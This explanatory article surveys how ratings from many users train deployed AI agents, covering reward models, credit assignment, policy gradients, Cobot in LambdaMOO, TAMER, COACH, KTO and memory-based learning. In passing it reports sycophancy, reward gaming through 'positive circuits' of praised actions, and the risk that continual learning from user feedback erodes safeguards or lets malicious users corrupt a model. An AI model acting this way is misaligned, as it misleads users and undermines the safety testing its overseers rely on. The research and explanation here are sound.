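# How Ratings from Many Different People Steer a Deployed AI Agent

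## Raters, ratings and the agent that learns from them

A deployed agent is an AI system that people already use and whose behaviour can change in response to what they do or say. Coding assistants, chatbots and the software that matches passengers with drivers can all be deployed agents. The company that runs the agent records how people react to the agent's work, turns those reactions into numbers, uses them to adjust the agent, and returns it to the same people. Anyone whose reaction is used this way is a rater, even if they don't know it.

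The technical methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives scores for them and learns to favour those that score well. Because many people's ratings shape a single agent, the subject also draws on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and on research into how voters control politicians when they can only reward or punish them afterwards.

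### The loop

The process has five steps.

1. The agent acts. It writes an answer, edits a file or books a table.
2. People respond. They press a button, complain, keep the work or throw it away.
3. A scoring rule turns each response, and sometimes silence, into a number. A positive number is a reward and a negative one a penalty.
4. Training software pools the numbers and changes the agent.
5. The changed agent meets the same people, and their next responses start the loop again.

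In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe such a loop for Composer, a coding agent built by the company Cursor. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from users' sessions, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases it.

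Step four changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing what to do. In each situation *s*, the policy gives every possible action *a* a probability, written π(*a* | *s*). For example, a coding agent that receives a vague request might start writing code with probability 0.7 and ask what the user meant with probability 0.3. If users reward the questions and penalise the guesses, training might shift both probabilities to 0.5, without anyone having to write a rule about vague requests. A language model's policy is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network influences the next.

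People cannot score everything an agent produces while it trains, so developers often train a reward model on past ratings to predict how a person would rate a new output. Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?* describes it as a copy of people's taste. If raters favour long answers, the reward model also gives long answers higher scores.

### Annotators and users

Professional annotators produce most of the preference data behind the best-known chat models, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer signs a contract with a data company, they agree on detailed written instructions covering corner cases and priorities, and the ratings arrive in weekly batches. A small contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks.

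Annotators are paid to apply a written standard, but they usually have no stake in the answer. Users know what they wanted and have to live with the result, but they have no guidelines and rate when they feel like it. Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the replies, as users always do when they rate their own conversations. The worry is that this could encourage sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

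Also, not all users give ratings. Tahaei (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reports a joint study with eBay that found the industry's feedback tools hard to discover, unclearly worded and designed with little attention to what users might gain from them. The users who do give ratings are probably an unusual minority.

### Explicit and implicit ratings

An explicit rating is one that somebody gives on purpose, such as a thumb up or down, a score from one to five, or a choice between two answers. Developers mostly train on comparisons. The annotator may mark a preference on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle, or on an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Lambert notes that training commonly discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which answer won. If both answers are wrong, the less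 wrong one wins and the model still learns from it.

Implicit ratings come from what people do anyway, such as whether a programmer keeps the agent's edit or a customer comes back the next day. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses the corrections that people make to an agent's drafts, which accumulate in the logs. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses follow-up messages. In its example, a user asks for YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that they had asked for only YES or NO. The method compares the probability that the model gives to each word of its answer with and without the complaint in its context, and trains on the difference.

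Every form of feedback leaves something out. A comparison gives no information about options the rater wasn't shown. Star ratings rank outputs but don't measure how much better one is than another. A supervisor who stops a robot marks its behaviour as unacceptable but doesn't show what would have been better. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) argues for learning from several forms of feedback at once, partly because each is incomplete. Implicit ratings, such as clicks and purchases, have the advantage of being free of the politeness that can distort what people say. A shopper may thank the agent warmly and still buy nothing. But implicit ratings have their own bias, because a click shows only that the user preferred one option to the others on the screen, not that any of them was good.

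There is decent evidence that complaints in conversation carry information a model lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 cases from real conversations and had two models revise the criticised answer with and without the user's complaint. The larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it; the smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. Another model scored the revisions, and on a sample of these conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotation (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact sizes of these gains deserve little trust. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy because the researchers also tested good answers they had broken on purpose, where they knew what the fault was. In that test the scorer's kappa was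 0.81, and the complaint raised the smaller model's success rate from 42.7% to 77.9%. These results concern the repair of a single answer and don't show whether training on thousands of such complaints improves a policy.

### Why ratings disagree

Raters have common interests when they would rank the agent's possible behaviours in the same order. For example, everyone who asks an AI travel agent for the time of the last train prefers the right time to a wrong one. Raters have conflicting interests when a behaviour that is better for some is worse for others. If an agent schedules one weekly meeting for a team split between London and San Francisco, an earlier slot is better for the members in London but worse for those in San Francisco.

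Ratings can disagree in either case, and for three quite different reasons.

People who give an agent feedback have different goals. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan. The objection is useful for helping that user but a poor guide to what others want from a pasta recipe. The researchers had a model judge whether real complaints should apply to everyone asking the same question, and it judged that 47.9% should. A human reviewer who checked 165 of these judgments agreed with 86.1% of them. This suggests that a developer who trains a shared agent on every complaint will also teach it many individual tastes.

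Raters can also disagree because they know different things. One of the deliberately broken answers in the same study gives a database command for deleting inactive accounts, but omits the condition that limits it to those accounts, so it deletes every account. Two administrators who want exactly the same thing could rate this answer differently, because one notices the omission and penalises it while the other sees a tidy command and rewards it.

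The last is noise. Baur and colleagues treat a rating as the output's underlying quality *R* plus a random error of judgement, which the rater then sorts into grades at a series of cutpoints ψ. The probability of grade *k* is

P(grade = *k*) = F(ψₖ − *R*) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − *R*), where F(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating needs only one cutpoint. If the cutpoint is 0 and the output's quality is 2, the chance of a thumbs-up is F(2), or about 88%, so roughly 12 in 100 raters will penalise a good output for no discoverable reason. A harsher rater with a cutpoint of 2 would approve of the same output only half the time.

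Noise on this scale is realistic. Naru News reports that two hired raters picked the same answer about 73% of the time in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study, which used human comparisons to train a model to follow instructions. Random choices would have matched 50% of the time. Hired raters work to shared instructions, so their disagreement presumably comes mostly from noise and differences in knowledge, and little from differences in goals.

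The cause matters because more data fixes only one of the three. Random errors cancel out as ratings accumulate, but errors that most raters share do not. To correct shared errors, the developer needs raters who can check the work, or has to wait and see how it turns out. When raters have conflicting goals, a larger sample measures the size of each group more precisely, but the developer still has to choose an aggregation rule, which turns many people's responses into one training target. A thumbs-down alone doesn't show which of the three causes produced it.

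### What a rating measures

Even a single rater with steady goals can give a misleading rating, because a rating may reflect the rater's approval in the moment, considered judgement or welfare. For example, a programmer approves a block of code because it runs. The next morning she reads it properly, judges it too tangled and wishes she had refused it. Eight months later, a flaw in the code harms her welfare by letting an intruder into her company's systems, and she may never trace the damage back to the code.

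Developers mostly record the first. Jackson and colleagues note that Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is enough time for a quick check but not for the user to discover the tangle or the intruder. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users' reactions, recommends trusting a verdict only when the user can check the result. It also suggests watching for later consequences, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking, though this means waiting longer for feedback.

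If the agent aims for users' welfare, somebody has to decide what welfare consists of. A developer who overrules users' considered judgement for the users' own good takes away some of the control that ratings were supposed to give them. Considered judgement is the safer target where people can inform themselves, but in the case of the intruder it would have come too late.

### How much agents learn from use, and whether they should

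For most users of AI in 2026, feedback changes the model slowly, if at all. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights of a leading model stay fixed once its developer releases it, so praise in a chat has no effect on them. The model's apparent memory is a separate store of notes that it can consult. User feedback may still shape a later release, though Lambert points out that some companies use it only to compare models.

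Faster feedback loops exist for narrow tasks. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, found confirmed deployments of reinforcement learning in a few areas, including video recommendation, notifications, ad bidding and driver dispatch, nearly all at a handful of very large firms. The survey's table omits Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from over 400 million requests a day.

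*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, observes that every online-learning model shipped so far learns the same thing across millions of users, because changing a model's weights takes far more data than any one person supplies. With present methods, an agent of this kind has to learn from all its users at once, so people who want different things from it share a single policy.

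The essay argues that models should learn much more from use. By its estimate, 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power goes into running models for customries, and almost none of that work improves the models, even though only deployment reveals what people want a model for and where it fails. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make the case more formally in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They use the term "train-then-fix" for the usual practice, in which developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it after its performance declines as the world changes. The world changes because the agent's own actions affect it, outside conditions shift, the people in charge revise their goals, and situations arise that training didn't cover. They argue that if an agent cannot master such a world in advance but still receives a reward signal, the best agent is one that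 never stops learning.

Their examples are encouraging but inconclusive. Lyft's self-updating system for matching riders with drivers brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year. Cursor's Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the model it replaced, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. That comparison doesn't show how well a policy retrained once a month on the same data would have done.

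The case against letting a model keep learning from feedback is mainly about safety. Transformer warns that if a model updated itself on every piece of feedback, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training. The same article reports computer scientist Yejin Choi's worry that safety test results may no longer hold for a model that has kept learning since it was tested. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites evidence that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data is harmless.

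Behdin and colleagues reply that frozen policies are not safe either, since they decay or need people to step in, and they recommend constant monitoring with a fallback policy. This is evidence against the idea that a policy tested once stays safe for good, but it gives much less support to the idea that frequent small updates are safer than an occasional large one that somebody has examined. Cursor takes a middle course with Composer, updating it often but testing it before each release. How safe this is depends on what the tests cover.

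A harder problem is that the paper's argument holds only where the reward signal "can be trusted", a condition the paper states openly. Its examples of reliable feedback are click-through rates, revenue and the rate at which users accept suggestions. These are reliable as counts, but revenue measures the company's interest, and a click or an acceptance records approval at the moment. An agent that never stops learning from them will therefore serve its users only to the extent that those numbers track what the users would conclude on reflection, or what does them good.

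## How a reward or penalty given afterwards changes behaviour

A rating comes after the action, so it can only change what the agent does in similar situations later. The training software has to work out which past action the rating belongs to, and then how far to raise or lower that action's probability.

### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which past action led to a late reward. Suppose an AI travel agent books a flight, a hotel and a taxi, and the traveller gives the trip one star. The hotel may have been dirty or the taxi late, but the traveller gives only one rating, after all the bookings, and it doesn't show which booking caused the low score.

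Even a delay of a fraction of a second causes trouble. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people watch an agent on a screen and press one key for approval and another for disapproval. In one of their tasks the agent drove a simulated car and chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, which is faster than anyone can react. Knox and Stone assumed that a key press referred to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. Each action then gets credit equal to the probability that it was the one the person meant:

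credit = ∫ f(*x*) d*x*, over the stretch of time that the action lasted,

where f(*x*) is the probability density of a delay of *x* seconds. If someone presses the key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds ago. The action before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the press. A quarter of the plausible range falls inside that stretch, so it gets 25% of the credit, and the two actions before it get 37.5% each.

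In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained a wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. They applied each rating to the decision made six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. They also used an eligibility trace, a running record of past actions in which each action's share of the credit shrinks by a constant factor λ at every step. With λ = 0.95, an action one second older than the newest gets about a fifth as much credit. For an especially strong reward they set λ to 0.9999, so an action a minute older still gets about 83% as much. By choosing how strong a reward to give, the trainer could apply it to the last moment or to the whole performance.

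These settings have to suit the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applied the same approach in a different environment, where it needed a delay of just over one second.

A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer covers hundreds of words at once, without identifying which ones were bad. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the simplest training method pushes down the probability of every token in a bad answer, including the correct ones. Training separates the good tokens from the bad only over many ratings, because harmless phrases also appear in good answers, where their probability gets pushed back up.

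### The policy-gradient update

Once the software has matched a rating to an action, it has to change the policy. A widely used rule is the policy gradient, which MacGlashan and colleagues write as

Δθ = α · *f* · ∇π(*a* | *s*) / π(*a* | *s*).

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, such as a language model's weights. The learning rate α sets the step size, *f* is the rating, and ∇π(*a* | *s*) is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely. A positive rating moves θ in that direction, and a negative one moves it the opposite way. The update divides by π(*a* | *s*) because the agent takes likely actions more often and so collects more ratings for them.

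A small example shows the rule at work. An agent has two possible actions, A and B, each with a score, and it chooses A with probability

π(A) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B).

For this policy the rule becomes simple. When the agent takes A and receives rating *f*, the score θ_A changes by α · *f* · (1 − π(A)), and θ_B changes by the same amount in the other direction. With a learning rate of 0.5:

1. Both scores start at 0, so the agent takes A half the time.
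2. The agent takes A and a rater gives +1. The change is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the scores become 0.25 and −0.25. The probability of A rises to about 62%.
3. The agent takes A again and a second rater gives −1. The change is now 0.5 × (−1) × 0.38 = −0.19, so the scores become 0.06 and −0.06. The probability of A falls to about 53%.

A penalty of the same size doesn't fully cancel the reward, because each change is multiplied by 1 − π(A), the probability that the agent would have done something other than A. That probability was 0.5 when the reward came and 0.38 when the penalty came, so the penalty made a smaller change.

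Reversing the order gives the same result. The penalty takes A down to 38%, the reward then has a factor of 0.62, and A again ends at 53%. There is no general bias in favour of rewards, because two penalties in a row cut A to 25%, a bigger move than the rise to 71% after two rewards. Averaged over the four possible sequences, the scores end where they began.

Pooling the ratings removes the leftover 3 points. The software collects both ratings first and calculates both changes from the same 50% policy, so they cancel exactly. When training Composer, Cursor pools ratings this way before each release. A smaller learning rate has almost the same effect. At 0.05, A ends at 50.03%. The effect of two disagreeing raters on an agent therefore depends partly on pooling and the learning rate, which neither rater can see.

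The effect of a rating also depends on which score counts as zero. If people rate from one to five stars and the software uses the stars directly, even a one-star rating is positive and makes the action more likely. Developers avoid this by subtracting a baseline, such as the average rating, so that a below-average rating acts as a penalty. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the method works with any baseline that doesn't depend on which action the agent took. If no baseline is subtracted and a missing rating is scored as zero, it doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

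### Cobot, an agent with 254 trainers

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes an early case of many people training one agent in public. The agent, Cobot, was a program in the Living Room of LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual mansion founded in 1990. Users talked by typing and could also hug, poke or spank one another with typed commands. Five to twenty people were usually in the room with Cobot. At first it only responded to them, mostly with statistics about who interacted with whom. On 10 May 2000 the researchers let it act unprompted and learn from people's reactions, and their results cover the period up to 10 October.

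Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions:

- It could stay silent.
- It had four ways to start a topic. It could propose sports, propose politics, or quote a sentence from the sports or the politics pages of the *Boston Globe*.
- It had two ways to start a "roll call", a word game in which somebody announces a phrase, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who agrees joins in. One used a noun from the recent conversation and the other a verb phrase.
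- It could comment on the mood of the room, for example that it was quiet.
- It could introduce two people who had never interacted in front of it.

Users rated Cobot with two commands, "reward" and "punish". Cobot also counted hugs as weak rewards and spanks as weak punishments, since people were already using these on it. It mainly assigned credit by a crude rule that counted each rating towards its most recent unprompted action. Standard reinforcement learning then passed some of the credit to earlier actions. Cobot also replied when people spoke to it, so if a user rewarded a reply, the software might credit a roll call from two minutes earlier. Isbell and colleagues accepted these errors as noise.

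The researchers gave each user a separate learner instead of having the whole room train one, and Cobot acted on a mixture of the policies learned for the people present. People in the room had different tastes, and a single learner would have had to discover that it mattered who was there. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a later and longer account, reports fewer than 700 training examples a month. With so little data, a learner that also had to track which of some 250 people were present would have learned too slowly to keep them interested. The researchers also expected a few enthusiasts to provide most of the training and didn't want them to control Cobot for everyone else.

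As the researchers expected, a few enthusiasts gave much of the feedback. Over the five months, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, about one every three and a half minutes. It received 3,171 feedback events (actions that drew at least one rating) from 254 users, so roughly 19 out of 20 actions drew no rating. Of these users, 218 gave 20 events or fewer and only 15 gave 50 or more. One user, whom the researchers call User M, gave 594, almost a fifth of the total.

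User M loved roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M came to choose one of the two roll-call actions with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 if it had chosen at random. User S gave feedback only 69 times, but each reward or punishment was about one and a half times as large as one of M's. S preferred comments on the room, and the probability of Cobot choosing these rose from 0.11 to 0.38. When either user entered the Living Room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that person's preferences, and when they left, it returned to a more even mix.

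Some of the learned preferences also depended on the situation. User O disliked roll calls mainly when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone, and trained it there. This user seemed to want Cobot to behave differently in private.

For the great majority of users, however, the learned policy stayed close to random, because they had given too little feedback to reveal a preference or perhaps had none. These policies still counted in the mixture. If Cobot had averaged the policy for M with that of one such user, the probability of a roll call would have dropped from 0.99 to about 0.61. Learning a separate policy for each user protected the room from M, but it also let users who had expressed no clear preference reduce the influence of those who had.

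#### Why the average reward fell

In most reinforcement learning experiments, a rising average reward shows that the agent is learning. But Cobot's average reward fell, both for the room as a whole and for M and S, whose preferences it had learned well.

The total amount of feedback, counted without regard to sign, fell as well, so praise hadn't given way to punishment. *Cobot*, a shorter report on the same experiment by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, offers two explanations. One is that tastes change, and novelty mattered so much in LambdaMOO that a popular feature could become irritating. The other is that people whose preferences stay the same stop giving feedback once the agent does what they want, because they see no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake.

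M and S are the researchers' main evidence for the second explanation, and they fit it well. But MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers who taper off may be tired. Contented and bored users both stop giving ratings, and a developer can't tell from a log of ratings which kind a user is. The experiment still shows that the average reward can fall while an agent learns exactly what its raters have asked for, so a developer who used the average to choose between versions of Cobot could have discarded the better one.

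Cobot's policy for M matched the ranking of M's rewards almost perfectly. Because Cobot learned the policy from those rewards, the match confirms that the training worked but doesn't show whether M enjoyed the evenings more. Some people enjoyed them less. The 2006 account reports complaints that Cobot made the room noisier, although much of that noise came from people asking it for statistics. The researchers gave users a command that stopped Cobot from speaking aloud for a while, and they let a group of regulars order it to ignore particular people.

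### Giving each rater an equal vote

Isbell and colleagues refer to Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (2000) for the details of how Cobot learned and combined its users' policies. Shelton notes that the same reward number can mean different things from different people, so a user who gives rewards twice as large as everyone else's shouldn't get twice the control. The method therefore never compares rewards between users. It uses each user's rewards only to estimate which behaviour that user likes best, then gives every user present equal voting power.

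In situation *x*, the agent takes action *a* with probability

π(*a* | *x*) = Σₛ αₛ(*x*) · vₛ(*a* | *x*) / Σₛ αₛ(*x*),

where the sums run over the users *s* who are present. Each user's effort αₛ adds up to 1 across all situations, and each user's vote vₛ adds up to 1 across the actions in a situation. Users can therefore concentrate their influence on the situations they care about, but they can't acquire more of it. They don't fill in any ballots. The algorithm casts the votes for them, and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which nobody could do better by changing their own vote while the others stay the same.

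Suppose that there is only one situation, and that Ana wants the agent to take action A 80% of the time while Ben wants it 30% of the time. Averaging their wishes gives 55%. But Ana could then pretend to want A every time, which would raise the average to 65%, closer to the 80% she really wants. Shelton's algorithm exaggerates both preferences for them, using a vote of 100% for Ana and 0% for Ben, so the agent takes A half the time. Neither of them could now gain by exaggerating.

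Ben wants A 30% of the time, so his vote of 0% becomes misleading when Ana leaves the room. The algorithm therefore stores each person's estimated wishes and recalculates the votes whenever somebody arrives or leaves, without new training.

Shelton concludes that no source of reward could do better by "lying" about what it wants. This holds for Ana and Ben, but the argument doesn't fully support the general claim. At a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their own vote while the other votes stay fixed. But a user who gives false rewards changes the estimate of their wishes, and the algorithm then recalculates everyone's votes. The paper doesn't prove that this can never help the user when there are many situations to trade off against each other.

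One of the simulations shows why simpler ways of combining rewards can fail. An agent moves around two loops that meet at a junction. One source gives a reward each time the agent passes through a door on the left loop, and the other does the same for a door on the right. If the software adds the rewards together, the agent circles one loop forever and never passes through the other door. Averaging the two sources' ideal policies works no better, because the policies disagree at every step along the top corridor, so the agent keeps changing direction near the junction. With Shelton's method, most of each source's influence goes to the junction, where the agent picks a side at random and then goes quickly around that loop. These simulations had only two or three sources, all perfectly consistent, whereas the Living Room had many people and they were inconsistent.

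### TAMER: predicting the rating

Cobot's learner treated ratings as rewards to accumulate over time, as most reinforcement learning does. This can go wrong with human trainers because they tend to give positive reward, as Knox and Stone found in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. If the agent gives a lot of weight to future reward, it may earn more by repeating a loop of praised actions than by finishing its task, after which the praise stops. Knox and Stone call this the problem of "positive circuits".

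TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, chooses actions without considering future ratings. The agent learns a function Ĥ(*s*, *a*) that predicts how a person would rate action *a* in situation *s*, and always takes the action with the highest predicted rating. When a rating *h* arrives, the software computes the error, *h* − Ĥ(*s*, *a*), and adjusts the function to reduce it. For example, if the function predicts 0.2 for an action and the person gives it 1, the error is 0.8 and the predicted rating for similar actions goes up.

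Knox and Stone let the agent ignore the future because, they argue, the trainer has already considered it. A person who sees a Tetris piece land badly knows what trouble it will cause and penalises the move at once, so the agent can treat the rating as a judgement of that move without working out the consequences itself. This assumes the trainer can foresee them, which is reasonable for Tetris but much less so for a coding agent whose mistakes take months to surface.

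TAMER also skips the update when there is no rating, since the trainer may be distracted or may have stopped rating because the agent is good enough. The agent therefore keeps what it has learned when a satisfied user stops rating it.

In one Tetris experiment, human ratings made agents learn much faster but limited how well they eventually played. Nine people, at least a quarter of whom couldn't program, used ratings to train TAMER agents. By the third game the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. A comparable method that learned from the game's score cleared about 5 by that point and needed 120 games to reach 50. Other automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, but most of the human trainers had stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

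### COACH: praise for improvement

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same rating whatever the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and participants rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The researchers had scripted everything the dog did. In the first two rounds, the bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog took a safe detour and the good dog took the shortest safe path. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

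People rated the same first step of that detour differently depending on how their dog had behaved before. The average rating was +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. Only the first group differed significantly from the others. People were rewarding the dog for improving on its earlier behaviour.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding, treats a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage:

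A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*).

Q(*s*, *a*) is how well things turn out if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its present policy, and V(*s*) is how well they turn out on average under that policy. The advantage of an action is Q(*s*, *a*) minus V(*s*). Suppose that asking a question is worth 10 and guessing is worth 4. An agent that does each half the time averages 7, so asking has an advantage of +3. Once it asks 90% of the time, its average is 9.4 and the advantage of asking is only 0.6, and when it always asks, the advantage is zero.

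In this account, the decline in feedback to Cobot is a sign of good training, because the trainer has nothing to correct once an agent behaves well. COACH also needs no new update rule, because it substitutes the trainer's rating for *f* in the policy-gradient rule, which allows *f* to be an advantage.

The dog experiment only partly supports COACH. A dog that takes the same detour three times has neither improved nor worsened, so its advantage should be about zero, but people gave it −18.3. They probably judged the dog partly against its past behaviour and partly against the task they had been told to teach.

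TAMER and COACH also respond differently to a weak reward. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to train a robot running TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier bursts, so TAMER lowered the reward it predicted for staying below the reward it predicted for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

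The robot learned five behaviours through COACH in under two minutes each, but the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under each of three kinds of feedback, including feedback that reports the advantage. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for all three.

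Praising improvement is harder when an agent has many raters, because each rater has to know how the agent usually behaves. A single trainer learns this by watching a robot for two minutes, but someone who uses a shared assistant once a month doesn't know it, and may praise an answer that a daily user would find ordinary or even disappointing. Their ratings then differ because they expect different things of the assistant, even if they want the same thing from it.

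### Reward models and changing standards

TAMER's prediction function resembles today's reward models. TAMER can compare every possible move and pick the best, but a language model has far too many possible answers for that. Developers instead sample some of its answers, score them with the reward model, and use the scores as *f* in a policy-gradient update.

A reward model is harder to train if people's standards shift during training. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) studied live ratings from 50 people who each watched agents play three video games for 5 to 10 minutes a game. The same person gave very different scores to similar stretches of play. Ji and Chen attribute this to rising expectations. In a game about finding an object, people may reward exploration early on and penalise it later, when they expect the agent to head for the goal. Their plots are consistent with this but don't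 separate changing standards from ordinary noise.

Their remedy is to trust a person's ratings only relative to others given at almost the same time. They take ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and turn them into 45 comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, the comparison counts as a tie. The reward model then learns scores *r* such that

P(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

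The Bradley–Terry model predicts which of two options a person will prefer using only the difference between their scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it predicts that the person will prefer A about 73% of the time. Because only the difference matters, a person who becomes stricter overall causes no problem as long as their ranking stays the same within each five-second window.

Ji and Chen train one such model for each person and then combine the models' outputs by voting. When individual feedback was good, the personal models produced better agents than models trained to predict the raw scores. Voting also worked well when the quality of feedback varied between people, and in the more complex games it outperformed rewards that experts had designed by hand.

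### KTO: learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Comparisons are hard to collect from a deployed chatbot, because each user usually sees one answer and presses one button. KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains a language model on such single verdicts directly, without pairs and without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, let

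v = σ(β · log[π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] − z), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

π_ref is a fixed reference copy of the model, often its state before this training began. The fraction measures how much more likely the answer has become since then, β sets how sensitive v is to that change, and z is a running baseline for how far the model has moved in general. A thumbs-up adds λ₊(1 − v) to the loss, so training raises v. A thumbs-down adds λ₋v, so training lowers it.

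The size of each push is proportional to v(1 − v). At the start v is 0.5 and this product is 0.25, its maximum. By the time a popular answer reaches v = 0.88, the product is about 0.1, so further thumbs-up have less than half their original effect. The push also shrinks for a disliked answer as v approaches zero. With KTO, therefore, a crowd of people who all press the same button can't keep moving an answer's probability with the same force. In the plain policy gradient, by contrast, a penalty for an action pushes harder as the action becomes rarer.

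The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains the method by saying that a thumbs-down should therefore count for more than a thumbs-up. But its default for both weights, λ₊ and λ₋, is 1, so the two verdicts count equally unless the developer changes the weights. That choice also affects how much influence each rater has. If λ₋ is 2 and λ₊ stays at 1, one objector can offset two people who were pleased.

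KTO suits the data that deployed agents produce, but the original paper, *KTO* (2024), does not test it in the full loop, where the model keeps learning from feedback on its own latest answers. The paper leaves this online use for future work.

### Storing feedback in memory

All of these methods change the agent's weights. An agent can also learn while its weights stay fixed, if the software around it saves lessons from past feedback and lets the agent look them up. The policy then becomes π(*a* | *s*, *m*), where *m* is whatever the agent has retrieved from its notes. Adding a note can therefore change the action probabilities, just as changing the weights can.

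Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested the effect of feedback after each attempt on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The agent had to search roughly 700 policy documents, talk to a customer played by another model, and make the right changes to a database. It attempted each task four times. One version kept no notes. Another was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote its own lesson from that. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The lessons were short rules of the form "when this happens, do that".

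With Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, the results were as follows.

| What the agent learned from | Success rate over all attempts | Tasks solved, first attempt | Tasks solved, fourth attempt | Chance of solving a task again after solving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4% | 6 of 97 | no upward trend | – |
| Success or failure | 10.3% | 5 of 97 | 14 of 97 | 88% |
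| Success or failure, plus corrections | 17.0% | 9 of 97 | 23 of 97 | 65% |

Verdicts of success or failure alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Corrections helped most with tasks that the agent couldn't otherwise do. Of the 84 tasks that the agent never solved without notes, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and 5 with verdicts alone. This makes sense, because an agent that learns only that it failed knows what to avoid but not what to do instead. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

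The notes also helped a model that hadn't written them. With the notes from Claude Sonnet 5's run, Mistral Large's success rate rose to 28.9%, compared with 17.0% with its own. Claude's success rate also rose with Mistral's notes, though by less, to 31.4%.

The agent was given the same tasks four times, so it may have been looking up answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, that the notes never included the customer's hidden instructions, and that a cached answer would be unlikely to help a different model. This is a fair defence, but as they acknowledge, the experiment provides little evidence about new kinds of task. They also ran each version only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

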